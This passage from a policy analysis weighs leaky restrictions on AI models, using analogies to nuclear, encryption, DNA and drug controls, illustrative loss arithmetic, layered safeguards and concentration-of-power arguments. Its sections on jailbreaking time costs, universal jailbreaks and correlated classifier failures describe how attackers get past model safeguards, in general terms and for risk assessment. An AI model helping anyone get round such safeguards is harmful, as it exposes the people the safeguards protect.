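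Controls on hosted models most resemble DNA screening. The supplier receives every request, can refuse it and can improve the filter after a failure. Very few companies supply the most advanced abilities. Control over a physical ingredient helps only partly, because users depend on the developer's computers only until somebody steals or distils the model. States have no agreement comparable to the NPT on which models companies may offer or to whom, so a user who is refused can look for a less careful company abroad.

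Published weights match PGP on every condition. The largest models are a partial exception, because most people would have to rent the hardware to run them.

### Where the comparisons break down

Drug laboratories use up their ingredients, so a shortage affects every new batch. Chips last for years, and a downloaded model can be used indefinitely. A crackdown on chip smuggling would therefore do more to stop a developer from adding computing power than to reduce what it already had, and a crackdown on downloads wouldn't affect existing copies. So AI has no equivalent of the sudden fall in methamphetamine purity that occurred within months.

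The nuclear comparison understates how useful a leak of model weights can be. Libya couldn't make a bomb from documents alone, but a person with a model's weights and a rented server has a working model, and may need very little else for a cyberattack. A biological attack is closer to the Libyan case because it also takes materials and a laboratory.

The NPT also has far fewer actors to influence: fewer than 200 governments, which have allies, trade and reputations to lose. Kemp thinks these pressures explain most of their restraint. Such pressures may persuade a government to stop its companies from publishing a dangerous AI model, but they would do little to deter an extremist or a criminal from using one. A treaty on AI would therefore have to control suppliers, whereas much of the NPT's success may have come from making governments less interested in having nuclear weapons.

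Technical barriers have also fallen much more slowly in the nuclear field than in AI. According to Kemp, the centrifuge took about two decades to come within reach of most states, which left time to negotiate a treaty and build an inspection agency. An AI capability can appear in an open-weight model within a few months of appearing in the best hosted one. Anyone who cites the NPT as a reason to expect AI controls to last has to explain how those controls would keep up with that pace.

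Encryption's history makes restricting AI look less promising than it should, because encryption is mainly protective. Weakening it harmed the people governments wanted to protect and gave them little in return. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and withholding it from attackers can make defenders safer if they get it first. PGP's spread is still a fair warning about trying to restrict something that people can already copy.

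The export rules behind FREAK did lasting damage because they required companies to deliberately weaken products that other people relied on. The US agencies' proposal to give suspected distillers altered answers could have a similar effect, because a customer flagged by mistake might build the errors into software that other people use. Refusing a chatbot user's request doesn't introduce this kind of weakness.

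DNA screeners have an easier task than AI companies in some respects. They examine a fixed sequence before shipping anything, and can hold an unusual order while they ask the customer to explain it. A chatbot has to respond within seconds to a conversation whose purpose may change with the next message. Trying another AI model is also much quicker than placing another DNA order. The repair by Wittmann and colleagues is therefore encouraging evidence that filters can improve, though it doesn't show much about how far a determined user benefits from going elsewhere.

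The methamphetamine studies have the best measurements of the four cases, but they measure harm across a large population. Hospital admissions reflect the behaviour of thousands of ordinary users, so discouraging half of them does a great deal of good. Dobkin and colleagues warn that a modest shortage may mainly affect the people who are least addicted. If AI restrictions likewise mainly discourage the least committed attackers, they could greatly reduce fraud or petty hacking, which many people commit, but do much less to prevent a catastrophe that one skilled and patient person could cause.

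## How should partial protection be weighed against none?

An imperfect restriction is worth having if it prevents more harm while it lasts than it causes. Against common crimes, a restriction can prevent most of the damage even if many attackers get past it. It achieves much less if attackers can download a similar model or if the most dangerous attackers are the ones who get past it. It may also achieve little if many attackers could each cause a catastrophe.

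### A simple estimate

The yearly loss from misuse of an AI model depends on four quantities:

*expected loss = number of willing attackers × share who get access × chance that each then succeeds × loss per success*

The numbers in this example are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose 1,000 criminals each want to use a new hosted model for one cyberattack a year. Of those who get access, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $10 million. With weak safeguards, 60% of the criminals get access, 30 of them succeed, and their victims lose $300 million. Better identity checks and classifiers then cut the share with access to 15%. On average, 7.5 attacks now succeed, and the yearly loss falls to $75 million. The stronger safeguards still let in 150 criminals, but they prevent $225 million of losses a year.

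If another developer publishes an equivalent open-weight model after seven months, the share with access returns to 60%. The restriction then saves about $131 million in the first year and nothing afterwards. Some criminals might postpone their attacks until they can download the model, which would reduce the saving.

The example also assumes that criminals without the model do no harm, but many would use other tools. If they would succeed 2% of the time with those tools, the restriction saves $135 million a year. If another AI model gives them a 4.5% success rate, the restriction saves only $22.5 million.

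An average success rate can hide large differences between attackers. Suppose 100 of the criminals are experts who succeed 32% of the time, and 900 are novices who succeed 2% of the time. The average is still 5%. With weak safeguards, 60 experts and 540 novices have access. If the restriction keeps out 450 novices and no experts, the number of people with access falls by three-quarters, but the loss falls only to $210 million. A company that reported only how many people it had blocked would make the restriction look more than twice as effective as it was.

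| Change to the original example | Saving in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | $225 million |
| An equivalent model is downloadable after seven months | $131 million |
| Excluded criminals succeed 2% of the time with other tools | $135 million |
| Excluded criminals succeed 4.5% of the time with another AI model | $22.5 million |
| The restriction keeps out novices but no experts | $90 million |

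Experts who get past the restriction matter less if AI adds little to what they can already do. Suppose the experts would succeed 28% of the time without the model, and the novices 0.2%. The model then adds about $121 million to yearly losses, mostly through novices, and the restriction prevents $81 million of that.

### What researchers have estimated

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed estimates of this kind for nine types of cyberattack. They cover how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of their attempts, their chance of success and the damage. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one type of attack, and the team also used language models as simulated experts.

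The results suggested that the best AI at the time increased the expected harm from seven of the nine types. AI did not consistently help either novices or experts more, so a developer can't assume that the experts who get past its safeguards gain little. The human experts disagreed much more about AI's effects on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about its effect on the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

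Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to Claude Mythos Preview in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion) and calculated that offering a model like Mythos Preview to the public through an API would add $67.9 billion. To represent restrictions, they multiplied the added cost by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public API access, lower for vetted users and sometimes above 1 for open weights.

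To bring the added loss below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. Anterola and colleagues think vetted access might achieve this, but only if independent audits confirmed that the identity checks, monitoring and other safeguards worked.

A restriction could miss that target by a wide margin and still be very valuable. On the same figures, one that cut exposure to 10% would leave almost $7 billion of added losses a year but prevent about $61 billion. Such a target helps a developer decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but whether a restriction is better than none depends on how much it prevents.

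The $67.9 billion is best read as an upper limit, which is how the researchers describe it. They chose the exposure factors themselves and divided the $500 billion among types of attack without independent data for each. They also left out everything defenders gain from AI. Almost three-quarters of the total comes from common attacks such as phishing, where they believe defensive AI is most mature. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of that part, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The paper also predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, so restricting a model at the level of Mythos Preview would now prevent much less.

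### Making attackers give up

Restrictions can also work by slowing attackers down. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate this effect for novices with less than $30,000 to spend. Each novice is willing to spend a certain amount of time on an attack, and getting around the safeguards adds to the time the attack takes.

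Suppose a project takes 30 days with an unprotected model and the safeguards add 60 days of jailbreaking. If 200 people would spend 30 days on it but only 50 of them would spend 90, the safeguards stop 150 people who could eventually have got past them. It is therefore useful to know how many hours testers need to find a jailbreak, even if they always find one.

The benefit can disappear quickly if someone posts a universal jailbreak online, since the next attacker doesn't have to spend those 60 days. But attackers still need time to finish the rest of the project. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk became unacceptable three months after such a jailbreak appeared, so a developer that repaired its safeguards within a month would have been in time. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and its result wouldn't apply to an attack that someone could finish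 in a day.

### When one success is a catastrophe

If a single success could kill a great many people, the chance that at least one attacker succeeds is more informative than the average yearly loss. For attackers who act independently, that chance is:

*1 − (1 − q × s)^N*

Here *q* is the share of attackers who get access, *s* is the chance that an attacker with access succeeds, and *N* is the number of attackers. The table uses the same illustrative restriction as before, which cuts access from 60% to 15%.

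| Attackers | Chance of success with access | At least one success, 60% access | At least one success, 15% access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 46% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 5% | Almost 100% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 45% | 14% |

The restriction makes a large difference when successes are rare, either because few people try or because most of them fail. If 1,000 attackers each have a 5% chance, somebody will almost certainly succeed anyway. But the average number of catastrophes still falls from 30 to 7.5, so the restriction is useless only if the first catastrophe would be so bad that the others hardly matter.

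Biological attacks appear to be among the rare successes, since the database described earlier contains so few plots. Anterola and colleagues tried to extend their estimates to biology but found too little evidence to produce a number.

A biological attack takes several steps, and the overall chance of success is the chances of completing each step multiplied together. If AI raises someone's chance of planning an attack correctly from 20% to 80%, but they have only a 1% chance of doing the laboratory work, their overall chance rises from 0.2% to 0.8%, which is still small but four times the original risk.

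A company that avoids seven months of fraud keeps the money, but a delay of the same length may only postpone a catastrophe. Suppose 20 people attempt a catastrophic attack every year, each with the 5% chance of success used above. A seven-month restriction lowers the chance of a catastrophe in the first year from 46% to 29%, but over five years only from 95% to 94%, because the risk returns in full when the restriction ends. The delay is much more valuable if people use it to build defences that reduce the later risk.

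In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander argues against spending political effort on an early ban on open-weight models. He thinks societies hate preparing for disasters but react strongly once one has begun. He concludes that people should press for early action only where waiting for a first, smaller disaster would be too late. He doesn't think hacking meets that test, because governments would respond long before attacks made the internet unusable. He expects the same of bioterrorism, because AI should make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective.

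Alexander recognises that bioterrorism is so rare that nobody may attempt an attack in between. This is a serious weakness in his argument, because the first warning could then be a catastrophe. A ban after the first attack also wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded. His argument is more persuasive for hacking, where daily attacks show how the danger is growing. It is weaker against filters on hosted models, which developers can introduce without winning a political fight.

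### Layers of protection

Developers usually combine several safeguards. Suppose an attacker has to get past an identity check, a classifier and account monitoring, and each stops 70% of attackers. If the three fail independently, 2.7% of attackers get through (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they always fail against the same people, 30% get through, the same share as with only one safeguard.

Safety specialists often explain layered protection with the Swiss cheese model. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article about medical accidents, compares each defence to a slice of cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice rarely causes an accident, because the next slice usually blocks the way, but harm follows when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

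Reason attributed the holes to active failures, which are mistakes and violations by people doing the work, and latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers unknowingly build in. A contractor who shares access to a restricted model commits an active failure. The setting that left Anthropic's bioweapon filters off for contractors for 11 months looks more like a latent condition. Organisations can look for and repair latent conditions before anything goes wrong, but it is hard to foresee exactly which mistake someone will make.

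The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the survey by Bengio and colleagues, recommends several independent, overlapping layers of protection for general-purpose AI. Some would be outside the model, such as controls on laboratory equipment and reagents. According to the report, this layered approach is unlikely to be enough by itself.

Attackers are harder to stop than accidents because they search for holes and can try again after a failure. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the Swiss cheese metaphor draws attention to randomness and away from deliberate action. Someone with a 2.7% chance of getting through on each independent attempt has about a 50% chance of getting through at least once in 25 attempts. Layers are much more effective if the developer also limits attempts, for example by closing accounts and making new ones hard to open.

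The benefit of adding a layer of protection depends on whether it fails in different circumstances from the others. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail 10% of the time, and a single method that failed 1% of the time would be safer. Dung and Mai discuss keeping AI systems from causing harm themselves, but the same arithmetic applies to access controls.

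Even a modest shared weakness can make layered defenses much less effective. Suppose one attacker in ten knows a trick that defeats all three layers in the earlier example, while each layer still stops 70% of attackers overall. About 11% of attackers would get through, four times as many as with independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would only reduce that to about 10%. Dung and Mai therefore recommend prioritizing methods that fail in different circumstances, even if each is less reliable.

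A single event can disable several defences that seem separate. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a nuclear bomb that fell from an aircraft as it broke apart. The fall disengaged one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, the aircraft's break-up made two more ineffective, and only the last one held.

AI safeguards may share weaknesses because developers build them from similar models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that AI models make more similar errors as they become more capable. It adds that an AI judge tends to favour models that resemble it. A classifier closely related to the model it protects may therefore miss a disguised request that also gets past the model.

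Trusted access programmes also make the filters depend on the identity check, so a malicious employee who passes the check faces weaker filters. Screening buyers of dangerous biological materials would be a more independent layer of protection, because neither a jailbreak nor a trusted AI account would help someone pass it.

### How much risk does a release add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a method for estimating marginal risk when a developer publishes a model's weights. It has six steps:

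1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added harm.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six could show by itself that open-weight models increased the risk, though that didn't make the studies wrong. These gaps also helped explain why researchers disagreed so much, since they had often examined different steps.

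Kapoor and colleagues then applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They judged that the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people was considerable, because people were already using open-weight models to make vast numbers of them, the models could run on a phone, and victims had no good defence. The marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws seemed low, because attackers and defenders had used other automated tools for years and defenders could use AI too.

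The 2024 assessment of software flaws depended on three stated assumptions: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. All three look less secure after 2026, when open-weight models came within months of the best hosted ones and volunteers could not repair flaws as fast as AI found them. The assessment also covered only the search for flaws, so anyone deciding whether to publish a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro would need a separate assessment of its ability to attack whole networks.

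Princeton Engineering's *For AI, secrecy often doesn't improve security* summarises a later article in *Science* by many of the same researchers. They warned that limiting access to models' inner workings would probably do more harm than good, but accepted that closed models are best in some areas. Like Anderljung and Hazell, they thought it better to stop fraudulent emails on arrival than to restrict AI.

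The method has limits, some of which its creators acknowledge. It doesn't weigh a model's risks against its benefits, and it can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. It can also mislead when several developers use it separately. If ten companies each publish a model that adds half a percentage point to attackers' success rate, each can truthfully call its contribution small, although together they add five points. A regulator could avoid this mistake by assessing similar releases together.

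### Costs to honest users and defenders

A restriction is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the losses it causes over the same period. In the original example, the restriction saved $131 million in seven months. If a million honest customers each lost $100 worth of useful work a year to refusals, false alarms and identity checks, their losses over those seven months would be about $58 million, and the restriction would be worth having. With three million such customers, the losses would be $175 million, more than the restriction saved.

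A developer can change this result without stopping any more attackers. If a better classifier halved the loss to each customer, the restriction would be worth having even with three million customers.

Denying defenders access is more damaging than inconveniencing ordinary customers, because it can make attacks more likely to succeed. The restriction in the example cuts the number of criminals with access by three quarters. If the remaining criminals became four times as likely to succeed because their victims' security staff had also lost access, the yearly loss would return to $300 million. Defenders without the model would also be more vulnerable to criminals who used other tools.

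Trusted access programmes reduce the harm from restrictions for the organisations they admit, but they may leave independent researchers, small hospitals and foreign universities without access. Broad orders do the most harm. The US directive of June 2026, for example, cut off cyber defenders at home and in allied countries.

Restricting weights can also make organisations more vulnerable to shared failures. If thousands of businesses depend on one hosted model, a flaw in it or a decision to withdraw it affects all of them at once. Kapoor and colleagues point out that open-weight models are easier to customise, so different organisations can run different versions. Open weights can reduce this kind of correlated failure, but they also make misuse harder to control.

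### Does restriction concentrate power?

Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that controls meant to make AI safe could create a more dangerous imbalance of power. He was responding to proposals that governments set safety standards for the most capable models and possibly license their developers.

He began from the premise that a general-purpose model is like a computer in that nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. Regulators who insist on such a guarantee will push companies to offer the public a limited service and keep the full model for themselves. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the few people with full access will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them. They can also use the model to build better ones, so their advantage will grow.

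Howard also expected people to get around the restrictions. Those who want power would steal the weights, pay to train their own model, or seek jobs at the companies and agencies that control access. The public would then have the weakest AI, while some of the least scrupulous people would have the strongest. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and protect sensitive equipment, such as machines that make DNA, while leaving model development open so that more people could study the dangers and help defend against them.

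Howard applied a similar argument to Anthropic in June 2026, in a thread quoted by Willison (2026). He objected that the company was using its best model for AI research while restricting others who wanted to do the same. He argued that a company that believed AI should slow down ought to bar itself from using its best model for such research and let everyone else have it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) likewise warns that "good intentions are not a governance system" and that an institution controlling access to the frontier can begin to see itself as the technology's governor.

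One reply is that the cost of training would concentrate power even without access restrictions. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) points to the trend towards bigger and more expensive systems. Even Kapoor and colleagues, who favour open models because they spread decisions more widely, doubt that such models would reduce concentration among chip makers.

Howard's prediction about leaks has been only partly right. He thought companies couldn't contain weights and that volunteers might train large models together on gaming computers. Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a leading company by the end of 2025, and the leading open-weight models of 2026 came from companies with large data centres. He was right that excluded organisations would find ways to catch up. But several of them published their models, which gave the public access to AI not far behind the best.

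Howard's argument is strongest against broad and permanent restrictions. A temporary filter on writing exploits gives a company much less power than a licensing system that controls who may build advanced AI. Fable 5's customers had access to the same abilities as Mythos 5's in most fields, so the restriction left a much smaller imbalance than the one he described.

The White House's list of trusted partners, with its unpublished criteria, is closer to what he feared. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez reject having to choose between open access to powerful models without adequate oversight and control by a few companies. They want policies that take safety seriously and still let many people innovate. The outside assessment and right of appeal discussed earlier would fit that aim, since they keep the restriction but limit the power of the people who run it.

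Concentrated power should be counted as a harm even though it is hard to express in dollars. It can be as difficult to reverse as publishing a model's weights. A restriction with a narrow purpose and an expiry date limits both dangers better than either indefinite licensing or immediate publication.

### When is a leaky restriction worth having?

In the simple estimate, a restriction is worth having if:

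*attackers × reduction in the share with access × added chance of success × loss per success × years it lasts > total cost over that time*

The added chance of success is attackers' chance of succeeding with the model minus their chance without it. For a catastrophe, the left-hand side should instead be the reduction in the chance of at least one success, multiplied by the loss. Because the quantities in the formula are multiplied together, a restriction is nearly worthless if any one of them is close to zero.

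| Result | When it is likely | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worth having | The model adds a dangerous ability, many of the people who would gain from it can't get past the controls, and defenders can use the delay | Limiting Mythos Preview to software makers and other defenders in April 2026 |
| Worthless | Attackers can easily get an equivalent, or nearly all the added harm comes from people who get through | Keeping Mythos 5 from someone who can run Kimi K3.1 Pro and wants to attack a small company's network |
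| Harmful | The restriction weakens defenders, costs honest users more than it saves, or leads people to drop a better precaution | The export rules that weakened encryption for ordinary users |

Limiting access to Mythos Preview is a good example because the partners repaired serious flaws in widely used software while most attackers lacked an equivalent model. The public also lost fairly little, since it could still use other models for most purposes.

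A restriction can move down the table within months. It may protect people at first, become worthless when someone publishes an equivalent model, and then do harm because honest users still face the delays and refusals. A developer or government should therefore set a review date when it introduces a restriction, and review it sooner if tests show that an open-weight model has caught up. At each review, the developer or government should have to show that the restriction still prevents enough harm to justify keeping it.
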